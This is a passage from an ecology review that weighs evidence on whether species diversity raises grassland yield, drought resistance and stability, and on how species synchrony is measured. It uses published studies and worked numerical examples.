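Loreau and Hector (2019) answered that the stricter baseline belongs to a different research programme. Researchers in their field ask whether a species-rich community works differently from a species-poor one, such as, at the extreme, a modern agricultural monoculture. Diversity consists of species living together, they argued, so subtracting every effect of coexistence would leave nothing to study. Pillai and Gouhier replied in 2019 that they had meant to subtract only the effects that follow from packing species together, not every effect of coexistence. They compared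 the standard result to finding that a jar with more marbles displaces more water.

Loreau and Hector have the better case on this point, at least for anyone deciding what to sow or conserve. The extra 120 grams of hay in the example are a real gain, even if they were predictable. The stricter baseline is useful for the narrower question of whether large mixtures do anything that pairs do not.

The second objection is that the partition treats yield as proportional to abundance, although sparse plants usually grow larger. Suppose a grass yields 400 grams at full density and 300 at half density. If two such grasses share a plot, each at half density and unaffected by the other, they yield 600 grams instead of the expected 400. Pillai and Gouhier regard the extra 200 as an artefact of how each grass responds to its own density.

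Loreau and Hector replied that experiments usually hold total density constant. If the two grasses were interchangeable, each plant would be crowded by both species, and the plot would yield 400. A yield of 600 would mean that each grass crowds its own kind but not the other, which is close to what most ecologists mean by complementarity.

The objection weakens the division into complementarity and selection effects more than it weakens the estimate of diversity's total effect. Pillai and Gouhier modelled three-species communities in which every species reached the same fraction of the abundance it reaches alone. No species gained at another's expense, yet the method produced a selection effect. They concluded that nobody should use it without checking that yield is proportional to abundance in every monoculture. Loreau and Hector accept that the method may be inaccurate when the relationship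 between yield and abundance is strongly curved, but they cite newer methods that allow for curvature and still find significant effects of diversity. In a separate reply to Wagg and colleagues, Pillai and Gouhier argued that one of these methods allows for curvature in how species interact, but not in how each monoculture responds to density.

### Yield and steadiness

Even a perfect partition would not explain why totals are steadier in richer plots, because it does not measure how the species fluctuate. Suppose the mixture in the first row of the table above varies from year to year. The first grass yields 320, 240, 320 and 240 grams over four years, an average of 280. The second averages 90 grams, and its yield may rise when the first grass's yield rises or when it falls.

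| Yields of the second grass | Total in successive years | CV of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 110, 70, 110, 70 | 430, 310, 430, 310 | 0.16 |
| 70, 110, 70, 110 | 390, 350, 390, 350 | 0.05 |

The average yields are the same in both cases, so the partition still gives 45 grams of complementarity and 25 of selection, but one mixture is three times as steady as the other.

As the BigBio calculation showed, a gain in yield can also steady the total indirectly. Huston's objection could therefore apply to stability too, since richer plots might be steadier only because they are more likely to contain a productive species. If the sampling effect had produced the entire gain in biomass in BigBio's 16-species plots, and a single species had dominated each plot, the CV would have been about 19% lower than in the monocultures, but the observed CV was about 40% lower.

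The sampling effect could explain why richer plots were more stable if the dominant species were also unusually steady for their abundance. At Cedar Creek, however, species prone to chance fluctuations made up more of the biomass in richer plots, and no single species took over the steadiest plot. Sampling may have contributed to the greater stability, but it is unlikely to have produced most of it.

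### Species do not disappear at random

Wardle's complaint about random draws applies even more strongly to the loss of species. An experiment that compares random sets of sixteen, eight and four species treats every species as equally likely to disappear. In real ecosystems, species that are rare, large or sensitive to stress tend to disappear first.

Suppose five species contribute 50, 20, 15, 10 and 5 units to some process, and two of them disappear. If the losses are random, 60 units remain on average. If the two smallest contributors disappear, 85 remain, and if the two largest disappear, only 30 do. Ordered loss therefore does more harm than random loss when the species that contribute most are the most likely to disappear, and less harm when they are the least likely. The surviving species may then expand into the space left behind, but this reduces the loss only if they do the same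 work as the missing species.

*Extinction and ecosystem function in the marine benthos* (Solan, Cardinale and colleagues, 2004) applies this reasoning to animals that live in the seabed and churn its sediment, a process that many other organisms there depend on. It uses data on 139 invertebrate species from Galway Bay in Ireland to model how sediment mixing would change as species disappeared. In some runs the losses were random, and in others they followed body size, rarity or sensitivity to stress. Extinctions generally reduced mixing, but the size of the reduction depended on how a species' extinction risk was related to its effect on the sediment. With random losses, the amount of mixing depended largely on whether one burrowing brittlestar, *Amphiura filiformis*, survived. These were simulations, so the results rely on assumptions about how the remaining animals would respond.

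Two field experiments with grassland plants reached opposite conclusions about the loss of less common species. In *Dominant species maintain ecosystem function with non-random species loss*, Melinda Smith and Alan Knapp (2003) removed rare and uncommon plants from intact prairie in Kansas, and separately thinned the dominant grasses. Over two growing seasons, a threefold reduction in the number of less common species did not change total productivity, because the dominant grasses grew more. Thinning the dominant grasses lowered total productivity.

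In *Realistic species losses disproportionately reduce grassland resistance to biological invaders*, Erika Zavaleta and Kristin Hulvey (2004) studied Californian grassland to find which species tend to be missing where diversity is low. They then planted communities that left species out in that order, and tested how well each resisted an invasive thistle. Resistance fell steeply as species were lost, and by much more than experiments with random losses had suggested. Entire functional groups disappeared sooner than they would have if species were lost at random.

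The order in which species are lost can affect whether whole groups disappear. Suppose twelve species belong to four groups of three, and six species disappear. If the losses are random, any given group has only a 9% chance of vanishing. But if the members of a group share a weakness, such as shallow roots in a drying climate, six losses can remove two whole groups.

The two experiments are compatible because they measured different things. Total productivity in a prairie depends mostly on its dominant grasses, which can grow into any space that the rare plants leave. Plants that use the same water as an invader at the same time of year may keep it out, even if they are not abundant.

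The order of loss can have a stranger effect on stability. In a hypothetical community of sixteen species that fluctuate independently and have equal CVs, one species supplies 70 grams of biomass and the others 2 grams each. Ten species disappear, and the survivors do not expand.

| Species remaining | Total biomass | CV of the total, relative to one species |
|---|---|---|
| All sixteen | 100 | 0.70 |
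| The dominant species and five scarce ones | 80 | 0.88 |
| Six scarce species | 12 | 0.41 |

Losing only scarce species leaves most of the biomass but makes it less steady. Losing the dominant species makes total biomass look much steadier when measured by its coefficient of variation (CV), because the survivors are equally abundant, even though the field now produces almost nothing. The CV alone therefore cannot show whether losing species was harmful.

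The timing of species loss matters as well as the order. Gonzalez, Mouquet and Loreau, in *Biodiversity as spatial insurance*, point out that species in an isolated patch of habitat may take a long time to die out, so the decline in the patch's functioning may be delayed too, which they call a functioning debt. The number of species rises with area to a power of about 0.15 within continuous habitat and about 0.25 among isolated patches. If a habitat with sixteen species shrinks to 1% of its area, the surviving patch should hold about eight at first and about five in the end. On a levelling-off curve they use as an illustration, its output would fall from 17.8 units to 16.0 and later to 14.3. An experiment that fixes the number of species in each plot cannot reveal this delay.

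### Whether the experimental plots resemble real grassland

Random draws also create combinations of plants that may not occur in nature. If the effect of diversity came mainly from those combinations, it would have little relevance to real meadows. Jochum and colleagues (2020), in *The results of biodiversity–ecosystem functioning experiments are realistic*, compared the plots of the Jena Experiment and BigBio with real grassland communities, using the identity, traits and evolutionary relationships of their plants. The experiments covered almost the whole range of real communities and also included some types not found in the real grasslands.

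Jochum and colleagues then discarded the unrealistic plots and repeated the analysis. For 10 of 12 relationships between diversity and an ecosystem function, the effect did not differ significantly from the one in the full data, although a difference is also harder to detect with fewer plots. This result is evidence against the objection that unrealistic mixtures drive the findings. It does not resolve the question of the order in which species are lost, because a set of realistic communities need not match the sequence a single meadow passes through as it declines. The researchers also say that they provide no direct evidence of strong or consistent relationships in real communities.

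Laura Dee and colleagues (2023), in *Clarifying the effect of biodiversity on productivity in natural ecosystems*, later found a different relationship in natural communities. They followed plots in 43 grasslands in 11 countries and estimated that, within a plot, a 10% increase in the number of species lowered productivity by 2.4%. Increases in the number of dominant native species raised productivity, but increases in the number of rare and non-native species lowered it, and experiments sow fewer rare and non-native species than nature contains. Comparing each plot with itself over time removes the effect of fixed differences between plots, such as soil, but it can't rule out every other cause that changes with time. The study also measured the level of productivity, not how steady it was.

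The sown experiments therefore give good evidence that the number of species, when chosen at random, affects both the yield of a grassland and its steadiness, and that neither fertiliser nor a single dominant species explains most of the gain in steadiness. They give much weaker evidence about what a meadow will lose as its species disappear in a particular order. A direct test would remove species in the order that drought, grazing or fragmentation removes them, and measure total yield for long enough to estimate its CV. Smith and Knapp measured for two growing seasons, which was long enough to detect a change in productivity but far too short to measure stability.

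## Resistance to and recovery from climate extremes

A meadow's coefficient of variation (CV) depends on every year in the record, so it is a poor measure of how the meadow does in its worst year. For example, one meadow might alternate between 220 and 180 grams per square metre for twenty years, while another yields 205 grams in nineteen years and 113 in a year of severe drought. Both have a mean of about 200 grams and a CV of 0.1, but the drought cuts the second meadow's yield by 45%, while the first never falls more than 10% below its mean. A short record may also contain no extreme year. A drought that comes once in twenty years on average has about a 60% chance of not occurring during a ten-year experiment.

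According to Tilman and colleagues, plots with more species at the Swiss site of BIODEPTH had been steadier over four years. But these plots were no more resistant when Pfisterer and Schmid imposed an eight-week drought on the experiment, losing as large a share of their biomass as plots with fewer species. Ecologists have disagreed about how to interpret the result since Pfisterer and Schmid reported it in *Diversity-dependent production can decrease the stability of ecosystem functioning* (2002).

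### Measuring the loss and the return

Resistance is how little a system changes during a disturbance, and recovery is how completely or quickly it returns afterwards. (Many ecologists call recovery "resilience".) Isbell, Craven and colleagues (2015), in *Biodiversity increases the resistance of ecosystem productivity to climate extremes*, defined both as ratios. If N is a plot's normal yield, E its yield in the extreme year and A its yield the year after, then

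Resistance = N/|E − N|

Recovery = |E − N|/|A − N|

The vertical bars mean that only the size of a change counts, not its direction, so the same formulas work for droughts and for very wet years. Here are two hypothetical plots, with yields in grams per square metre:

| | Plot with many species | Plot with few species |
|---|---|---|
| Normal yield | 500 | 200 |
| Yield in the drought | 400 | 160 |
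| Yield the year after | 450 | 180 |
| Loss in the drought, in grams | 100 | 40 |
| Loss in the drought, as a share of normal | 20% | 20% |
| Resistance | 5 | 5 |
| Recovery | 2 | 2 |

Both plots lose a fifth of their yield and then recover half of that loss, so both ratios are the same for the two plots. But the richer plot loses two and a half times as much in grams.

The total yield lost to a drought depends on both ratios. If each plot keeps halving its gap every year, its losses are 20%, 10%, 5% and so on, which add up to 40% of a normal year's yield. A plot that lost 40% in the drought and was back to normal a year later would lose the same total, despite having half the resistance.

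### The dispute over the Swiss drought

The Swiss plots with more species produced more biomass before the drought. Like the plots in the table, they lost the same proportion of it as the plots with fewer species, but more in absolute terms. Pfisterer and Schmid interpreted this larger absolute loss as lower resistance. They suggested that the drought had weakened the complementarity between species that normally raises a mixture's yield.

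Tilman and colleagues interpreted the same data as showing no effect of diversity on resistance, because they measured stability in proportion to the mean. Griffin, O'Gorman and colleagues (2009) also preferred the proportional measure in *Biodiversity and the stability of ecosystem functioning*.

Both descriptions of the data are correct, and which one matters depends on what someone needs from the field. A farmer who keeps just enough livestock to eat a normal year's hay has to replace 100 grams per square metre on the richer plot and only 40 on the poorer one. A farmer whose animals need only 150 grams per square metre has 250 grams to spare on the richer plot and 10 on the poorer one.

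The absolute measure is weak evidence that diversity itself does harm, because any productive field, diverse or not, loses more grams than a less productive one when both lose the same share. In the table, the richer plot's advantage shrinks from 300 grams to 240, the same 20% that each plot lost. If the drought had especially reduced the advantage that comes from mixing species, the richer plot would have lost a larger share than the poorer one.

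Nine months after the drought, however, the Swiss plots with more species had recovered less well than those with fewer. Griffin and colleagues caution that most measures of recovery, including this one, are still affected by how much was initially lost. To separate recovery from the initial loss, an experimenter would have to remove the same share of every species, which real droughts don't do.

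By 2009, experiments on resistance had produced mixed results. Griffin and colleagues counted 17 results from 13 studies of drought, heat, cold and invasion. More diverse communities were more resistant in five, less resistant in four and no different in eight. The Swiss experiment appears twice in this count, once as "no effect" and once as a negative effect, only because of the two measures. The Cedar Creek drought of 1987–88 counts as a positive result for resistance, but when Tilman reanalysed the data in 1996 to remove confounding factors, he no longer found an effect on recovery.

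Griffin and colleagues suggested why diversity might not help. If a mixture grows more biomass, its plants need more water, so the same drought affects each of them more. This could cancel the benefit of having species with different tolerances. In one experiment with up to eight grassland species, richer communities lost a larger share of their biomass because they needed more water than they could take up. If this explanation is right, diversity should help most where richer plots were no more productive to begin with. Three studies fit that pattern, but Griffin and colleagues thought these were too few for a firm conclusion.

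### Wet and dry years in 46 experiments

Isbell, Craven and their co-authors had far more data, from 46 experiments in Europe and North America in which researchers had set the number of grassland species. They relied on naturally occurring weather. For each harvest, they compared the water balance of the preceding twelve months (rainfall minus the water that the local climate could evaporate) with the record for the same place since 1901.

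| Class of year | How often such years occurred historically | Years in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely dry | Less than once in ten years | 18 |
| Moderately dry | Between once in four and once in ten years | 32 |
| Normal | The middle half of all years | 87 |
| Moderately wet | Between once in four and once in ten years | 37 |
| Extremely wet | Less than once in ten years | 21 |

Seven experiments had only normal years or no normal years, so they could not be used in the comparison. That left 39 experiments for measuring resistance and 31 for measuring recovery, which also requires a harvest in the following year.

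During wet and dry events, yield changed by about 50% in plots with one or two species (a resistance of 2) and by about 25% in plots with 16 to 32 species (a resistance of 4). The benefit of diversity appeared in both wet and dry events, whether Isbell and colleagues summed the water balance over three months or two years. It remained when they left out the monocultures, though it varied considerably between experiments. Plots with more species were more productive in every class of year, including drought years.

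Diversity had no clear overall effect on recovery. After wet events, plots with more species ended up further from normal than plots with fewer. After dry events they ended up slightly closer, but the difference was not statistically significant. Plots of all kinds often returned to normal within a year or overshot it. Isbell and colleagues suggest that drought may leave unused nutrients in the soil and reduce the number of plant-eating animals, making the next year's growth unusually strong.

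### How the measure shapes the result

Overshooting lowers a plot's recovery score. A plot that falls from its normal 200 grams to 160 scores 2 if it yields 180 the next year, and also 2 if it yields 220, because both are 20 grams from normal. Scoring them equally makes sense if the aim is constancy, but a farmer would prefer the 220. Plots in the 46 experiments had an average recovery score of only about 1.1, often because they had greatly overshot their normal yield rather than because they were still below it.

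Ignoring the direction of change creates a more serious problem, because the formula then counts ordinary variation as a response to the weather. Suppose that wet and dry years have no effect, and that yields vary around normal in a bell curve with a CV of 0.4 in monocultures and 0.2 in mixtures. The average departure from normal is about 0.8 times the CV, so in any year labelled extreme, yields will differ from normal by an average of 32% in monocultures and 16% in mixtures. The mixtures will therefore look twice as resistant. Recovery, averaged on the logarithmic scale that Isbell and colleagues used, will be about 1 in both, because yields are typically as far from normal in the next year as in the labelled one.

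They found something close to this, with a twofold difference in resistance and a recovery near 1 that did not clearly depend on diversity. Yields tended to fall in dry years and rise in wet ones, so the weather mattered. But some of the apparent resistance may just be a second measurement of the lower CV of richer plots. Applying the same formula to the normal years would show how much of it is.

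The choice of baseline can also make diversity appear to increase resistance to drought when it doesn't. Suppose two plots normally yield 200 grams. In a wet year, the plot with few species rises to 280 and the plot with many rises to 220, and in a drought the next year both fall to 160. Both yields are then 20% below normal, but relative to the wet year the species-poor plot has lost 43% and the species-rich plot 27%. This difference arises only because diversity damped the response to the wet year. Isbell and colleagues avoided this problem by using the average of all normal years as their baseline. However, they found a stronger effect of diversity when one event followed another, and they doubt that anyone can fully separate resistance from recovery when disturbances are frequent.

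Measures of recovery are also biased, because a plot that loses more has more to regain. Suppose two plots start at 200 grams. One drops to 180 and then yields 190, while the other drops to 100 and then yields 180. The second plot has a recovery of 5 and the first only 2, even though the second yielded less in both years.

### Imposed droughts, managed meadows and forests

When researchers impose a drought, they can compare sheltered and unsheltered plots in the same year, which removes much of the ambiguity. *Species richness effects on grassland recovery from drought depend on community productivity* (2017) describes the first such experiment to vary diversity at several sites. The researchers kept rain off grassland at five temperate and Mediterranean sites for 72 to 98 days, setting the length at each site so that the drought was equally extreme by local standards. The drought reduced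 biomass by 30%.

Bazzichetto, Sperandii and colleagues (2024), in *Biodiversity promotes resistance but dominant species shape recovery of grasslands*, studied 150 plots of working German grassland from 2009 to 2019. They measured resistance as the logarithm of the ratio of a plot's yield in a drought year to its median yield over the whole period. This index is positive when yield is above the median and negative when it is below, so random variations tend to cancel instead of adding to the apparent response.

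The evidence from forests is more limited than that from grassland. Griffin and colleagues describe a 64-year study of conifer stands in the Sierra Nevada by DeClerck and colleagues (2006), but each stand had only one to four species. The table compares the results with those from grassland.

| Study | Did richer communities lose a smaller share? | Did they recover better? |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss plots, imposed drought | No difference | No, they recovered less well |
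| Isbell and colleagues, 46 experiments | Yes | No clear effect |
| Five sites, imposed drought | No difference | Yes, but only in less productive communities |
| Bazzichetto and colleagues, German grassland | Yes, in extreme droughts | It depended on the weather afterwards |
| Sierra Nevada conifers | No difference | Yes |

Richer communities did not lose a larger share of their yield in any of these five studies, although they did in three of the smaller experiments that Griffin and colleagues reviewed. The five studies agree on little else. The two imposed droughts, which give the cleanest comparison, showed no effect of diversity on resistance. Recovery has no consistent relationship with diversity in either the older or the newer studies.

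The German results are encouraging because they come from real meadows and from an index that noise is less likely to inflate. But farmers fertilise and mow some of these meadows more than others, and the heavily managed ones have fewer species, faster-growing plants and higher yields. Bazzichetto and colleagues adjusted for management intensity. They favour the explanation that species with different leaves and growth habits insure each other, but they also note that diverse meadows usually contain more stress-tolerant plants. The tolerance of those plants, rather than the differences among species, could explain why a diverse meadow resists drought.

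To measure recovery, Bazzichetto and colleagues divided each year's yield by the previous year's, which gives higher scores to plots that have just lost a lot of yield. Using the water balance of the three months before harvest, they found that species-poor meadows rebounded more than species-rich ones when a normal year followed the drought, but less when a moderately wet year followed. With a twelve-month balance, species-poor meadows seemed to rebound more after a moderately wet year, though the evidence was marginal. They recommend landscapes that contain both kinds of meadow, so that some keep their yield during a drought and others regrow quickly after it.

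It remains unclear whether diversity helps in droughts that last for several years. In the 46 experiments, diversity raised resistance even when Isbell and colleagues defined climate events by water balance accumulated over two years. In the German meadows, species richness was linked to resistance to extreme drought when drought was measured over three or twelve months, but not over twenty-four. Neither result tests the question directly, because a low two-year total can come from one very dry year and one ordinary year, which gives plants a chance to recover.

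In the Sierra Nevada, stands with more conifer species also did not grow more steadily from year to year. Griffin and colleagues suggest that this may be because all the stands held few species, which responded to changing conditions in much the same way. Grossiord and colleagues (2014) titled their study *Tree diversity does not always improve resistance of forest ecosystems to drought*.

### When few species can cope

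A mixture offers protection only if some of its species can withstand the event. Suppose a plot holds sixteen species drawn at random from a large pool, and a drought stops the growth of those that can't tolerate it but leaves the rest unharmed. If each species keeps to its share of the plot, the mixture retains the same fraction of its yield on average as a single random species would, but with much less risk of losing everything. If the survivors can fill the whole plot, the mixture retains its full yield unless all sixteen fail.

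| Share of the pool that tolerates the drought | Average yield retained, one species | Average yield retained, sixteen species, survivors fill the plot |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

In this example, the benefit of diversity grows as the drought gets worse, then collapses once almost no species can cope. Results from moderate droughts could therefore lead us to overestimate how much diversity would help in a much more severe one. The last column is also optimistic, because surviving plants need time and water to spread, which they lack in a severe drought.

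Grassland studies provide little direct evidence of such a limit. In the 46 experiments, diversity may have raised resistance less in extreme events than in moderate ones, but the difference was only marginally significant. Bazzichetto and colleagues found the reverse, that the advantage of species-rich meadows appeared in extreme droughts.

Neither study could test the limit properly, because both counted any drought rarer than once in ten years as extreme, and long-lived grassland plants have to survive several of those. A once-in-a-century drought has only about a 10% chance of falling within a ten-year experiment, so researchers would have to impose increasingly severe droughts on the same mixtures to find where diversity stops helping.

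Griffin and colleagues suggest that species may all respond alike if conditions change by more than the community can tolerate. The closest evidence is a study they cite, Allison (2004), of seaweeds on a rocky shore. Under heat stress, communities with more functional groups lost more biomass than those with fewer, but recovered better afterwards.

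## Synchrony between species in long-term field records

Species can respond alike even without an extreme event. A cold spring can set back most of the birds in a wood, and a wet one can favour most of the plants in a meadow. The sown grassland plots are a poor guide to how common this is, because researchers chose their species and weeded out newcomers. Ecologists have therefore used long records of natural communities to find out whether species usually offset each other's fluctuations (compensatory dynamics) or rise and fall together.

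### The variance ratio

A common test compares the variance of the total with the variance it would have if the species fluctuated independently:

Variance ratio = variance of the total / sum of the species' variances

The difference between the top and bottom of the ratio is twice the sum of the covariances, so the ratio is below 1 when the covariances are negative on balance and above 1 when they are positive.

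Suppose two songbird species in a wood each number 60 pairs in four years out of eight and 40 pairs in the other four. Each has a mean of 50, a variance of 100 and a CV of 0.2. The variance ratio depends on how many of their good years coincide.

| Good years in common | Covariance | Variance of the total | Variance ratio | CV of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 400 | 2 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 50 | 300 | 1.5 | 0.17 |
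| 2 | 0 | 200 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 1 | −50 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 0 | −100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A ratio of 1 doesn't prove that species fluctuate independently, because positive covariances among some species can cancel negative ones among others.

### A survey of 41 communities

In *Compensatory dynamics are rare in natural ecological communities* (2007), Houlahan, Currie and colleagues used covariances to test for compensation in 41 natural communities of plants and animals, at a range of spatial scales. They reasoned that if competition drives yearly changes in abundance, then when one species increases, others should decline, so covariances within a community should be negative on average. They found that compensation was rare.

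The strictest form of the prediction comes from Stephen Hubbell's neutral theory, which treats individuals of all species as equivalent. It assumes that their total number stays constant, so one species can gain only what others lose, and the variance ratio is 0. Houlahan and colleagues found few communities with a ratio close to 0.

Most communities had positive net covariance: 31 of the 41, according to Gonzalez and Loreau (2009) in *The Causes and Consequences of Compensatory Dynamics in Ecological Communities*. (They write of variance ratios "greater than zero", but presumably mean positive net covariance, since the ratio is never negative.) Houlahan and colleagues inferred that shared influences such as temperature and rainfall drive year-to-year fluctuations more than competition does.

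### What positive covariance leaves open

Gonzalez and Loreau thought this conclusion might be premature, partly because the survey had no null test to show which ratios differed from 1 by more than chance. Researchers often run such a test by shuffling each species' yearly counts and recalculating the ratio many times, but shuffling also removes any tendency for one good year to follow another. Two slowly changing populations can easily drift in opposite directions by chance, and comparing them with shuffled records may make this look like compensation. Gonzalez and Loreau cite an analysis of fisheries data in which this error would have produced a false finding of compensation.

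Better tests haven't reversed the overall pattern, however. *Null model analyses of temporal patterns of bird assemblages* found mostly positive and random associations.

A more basic objection is that covariance does not measure competition. Suppose two species share a habitat that supports 200 animals in good years and 100 in bad ones.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
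| First species | 120 | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| Second species | 80 | 120 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 200 | 200 | 100 | 100 |

The two species' shares of the total alternate between 60% and 40%, so one gains whatever share the other loses. Yet the variance ratio is 1.43, because good and bad years move both populations in the same direction. Gonzalez and Loreau point out that a neutral model whose total can fluctuate also predicts positive covariance between abundances. We should therefore expect positive covariance even from identical species competing for the same space.

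According to *Looking for compensation at multiple scales in a wetland bird community*, compensation is most likely when the environment varies and either space is limited or a resource is strongly limiting. In other conditions, species that respond differently to temperature can still fluctuate together because a stronger influence, such as drought, affects them all.

Nor does positive covariance mean that extra species fail to steady the total. In the songbird table, the total has a lower CV than either bird even when three of their four good years coincide. For n species with equal means and variances,

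CV of the total = CV of one species × √(variance ratio/n)

If twenty such species have a variance ratio of 3, the CV of their total is only 39% of each species' CV. Houlahan and colleagues' result is evidence against widespread compensation, but not against a portfolio effect.

Gonzalez and Loreau also note that the survey's data from Portal, a research site in Arizona, left out the small mammals, which are among the best examples of compensation. Researchers there removed three dominant species of kangaroo rat from experimental plots, and for many years the resident rodents did not make up for the loss. A pocket mouse then colonised the plots, and since 1995 it has made up for 66% of the energy that the kangaroo rats would have used each year. Neither a short record nor a study of the original residents alone would have shown this. But the replacement followed a permanent loss, so it doesn't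 contradict a claim about year-to-year fluctuations.

### Trends and timescales

Long-term trends can hide synchrony. Suppose one species is increasing and another is declining, while good and bad weather affects both equally.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing species | 60 | 60 | 100 | 100 | 140 | 140 |
| Declining species | 160 | 120 | 120 | 80 | 80 | 40 |
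| Total | 220 | 180 | 220 | 180 | 220 | 180 |

The weather adds 10 to both species in odd years and subtracts 10 from both in even years, so their short-term fluctuations are perfectly synchronous. Yet the variance ratio is 0.16, which on its own suggests strong compensation.

Picó, Almaraz and Godoy (2026), in *Species Accumulation Stabilizes the Synchronous Responses to the Environment of Vertebrate Communities*, describe a way to remove such trends. It replaces the ordinary variance with one based on three successive years at a time:

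T3 = Σ(xᵢ − 2xᵢ₊₁ + xᵢ₊₂)² / [6(n − 2)]

Here xᵢ is the abundance in year i and n is the number of years. The expression in brackets is zero whenever three values lie on a straight line, so a steady trend adds nothing. Dividing by 6 makes T3 equal the ordinary variance, on average, when the years are independent. For the two species above:

1. The first three values of the increasing species give 60 − 120 + 100 = 40. The next three give −40, and the pattern repeats.
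2. The four squares add up to 6,400. Dividing by 6 × 4 gives a T3 of 267.
3. The declining species also has a T3 of 267.
4. For the total, the expression alternates between 80 and −80, which gives a T3 of 1,067.
5. The variance ratio is now 1,067/(267 + 267) = 2, the highest possible value for two species.

Counts of three Antarctic seal species show a similar effect. In *Temporary Absence of Warming in the Northern Weddell Sea Validates Expected Responses*, the mean correlation between species was 0.16 for the counts but 0.75 for the changes from one count to the next.

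The same seal counts show how unequal abundances affect a synchrony index. For one pair of species, the correlation between counts was −0.02, but the synchrony index φ was 0.99. This can happen when one species varies so much more than the other that the total follows it. The variance ratio can instead understate synchrony. If one species has a standard deviation of 10 and another of 1, the ratio can't exceed 1.2 even if their counts are perfectly correlated.

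Whether to remove a trend depends on the question being asked. The two hypothetical species have opposite trends, which keep their total between 180 and 220 and so benefit anyone who relies on that total. The benefit is temporary, because at this rate the declining species will disappear two years after the table ends.

Removing trends still leaves fluctuations of different lengths mixed together. Wavelet analysis separates them by duration and date, so researchers can compare the variation in the total with that of the species at each duration and date. Gonzalez and Loreau describe an experiment in which researchers added pulses of nutrients to artificial ponds. The species of zooplankton, tiny drifting animals, were synchronous over 10 to 20 days, in time with the pulses, but compensated for each other over about 60 days. An annual survey would have missed both patterns because they occurred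 over periods much shorter than a year.

Vasseur, Fox and Gonzalez (2014), in *Synchronous dynamics of zooplankton competitors prevail in temperate lake ecosystems*, used wavelets to analyse 58 long lake records. Compensation appeared in about 14% of combinations of lake, period and timescale, but not consistently at any one timescale. Synchrony was far more common at every timescale, and at the annual timescale it occurred everywhere. The two patterns can coexist in one lake. Vasseur and colleagues suggest that the causes of compensation may be local, while those of synchrony act over much larger areas.

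### Synchrony and stability in 79 sets of plots

Valencia, de Bello and colleagues (2020), in *Synchrony matters more than species richness in plant community stability*, combined 79 data sets covering 7,788 plots of natural and semi-natural vegetation, each with at least six annual measurements. Many of the data sets included treatments such as fertiliser or fencing against grazers. Their main index of synchrony was the natural logarithm of the variance ratio. This index is 0 when the covariances between species sum to zero.

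| Relationship between plots | Data sets in which it was significant |
|---|---|
| Higher synchrony, lower stability | 71% |
| More species, higher stability | 29% |
| More species, lower synchrony | 8% |

The first two figures are not a fair comparison of synchrony with the number of species, because the variance of total biomass is used to calculate both synchrony and stability, but not the number of species. Suppose two plots have the same mean biomass, 100 grams, and the same summed species variances, 100. If the total has a variance of 100 in one plot and 400 in the other, the variance ratios are 1 and 4 and the stabilities are 10 and 5. With the mean and the summed variances fixed, quadrupling the ratio must halve the stability, whatever caused the synchrony.

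Valencia and colleagues partly addressed this with a null model in which species fluctuated independently. Synchrony explained 2% of the variation in stability in the null model, compared with 19% in the real plots, so chance differences in synchrony between plots account for little of the relationship. The comparison can't show why some plots are more synchronous than others.

The result was reversed for the number of species, which explained 6% of the variation in stability in the real plots and 16% in the null model. Extra species were therefore associated with less stability than they would be if species fluctuated independently. Valencia and colleagues attribute this to synchrony, which in most communities was higher than the null model predicted. The average difference was small, with a mean log ratio of −0.02 (a variance ratio of about 0.98) in the real plots and −0.08 (about 0.92)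 in the null model. An average ratio so close to 1 suggests that positive and negative covariances roughly balanced across the plots as a whole, although opposite trends between species in some plots may have lowered the ratio.

Diversity may still matter in the data sets outside the 29%. Some had too few plots or years to detect a modest effect, and plots with more species may differ in soil, climate or management in ways that mask it. Because of such differences, a positive correlation also can't establish that adding species to a plot would make it more stable.

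Valencia and colleagues recommend maintaining dominant species with different adaptations rather than simply increasing the number of species. The advice is reasonable because dominant species contribute most to the variance of the total, but the study didn't test it directly.

### Other animals and newer records

Synchrony seems to be stronger among land vertebrates. Picó and colleagues analysed 124 communities of mammals, birds and reptiles, each with 2 to 46 monitored species and at least ten years of counts. The average correlation between species was positive in about 84% of the communities. Communities with more species still had steadier totals, whichever index of synchrony the researchers used and whether or not they removed trends.

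The choice of index did change how more species appeared to steady the community's total. With φ, they seemed to do so by lowering synchrony, partly because φ falls automatically as independent species join a community. With an index based on covariances, communities with more species had higher synchrony, and having more species seemed to steady the total through a separate, direct effect. Removing trends weakened the link between synchrony and stability with both indices. Picó and colleagues also caution that researchers tend to monitor similar species together, since one method can count them all, and similar species may be especially likely to respond alike.

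Rodrigues, Rissanen and colleagues (2025), in *Cross‐Taxa Analysis of Long‐Term Data Reveals a Positive Biodiversity‐Stability Relationship*, used Finnish monitoring records of birds, butterflies, moths, phytoplankton, and small and large mammals, spanning 15 to 20 years at each site. Communities with more species were generally more stable, but the mechanisms differed between groups, so a result from plants may not explain the stability of birds or moths.

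### Whether species are becoming more synchronous

If synchrony comes mostly from shared responses to the environment, then changes in climate or land use could increase it. The evidence on warming is suggestive but limited. *Impacts of climate and reduced ice cover on trophic structure* cites a study of a subtropical lake in which warming made plankton communities less stable and increased synchrony between the yearly fluctuations of phytoplankton and the zooplankton that eat them. Valencia and colleagues found that vegetation was less stable at warmer sites, and Picó and colleagues found the same for vertebrates. But warm and cold places differ in many other ways, so these comparisons don't show what will happen as one place warms. Only five of the plant data sets, with 122 plots, included experimental changes in climate.

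A more variable environment does not necessarily make species more synchronous. *Community Synchrony in Aquatic Macroinvertebrates Is Unrelated to Environmental Variability* found that synchrony differed between groups of animals that feed in different ways.

The evidence on nutrients and land use is more extensive but still inconsistent. In Valencia and colleagues' data, fertiliser reduced synchrony and more intense grazing increased it, whereas some earlier studies suggested the opposite for both. Excluding herbivores reduced synchrony and made the vegetation steadier. The fertiliser result is hard to interpret because added nutrients can make some species increase for years while others decline. These opposite trends lower the synchrony index even if every species responds to the weather in the same way.

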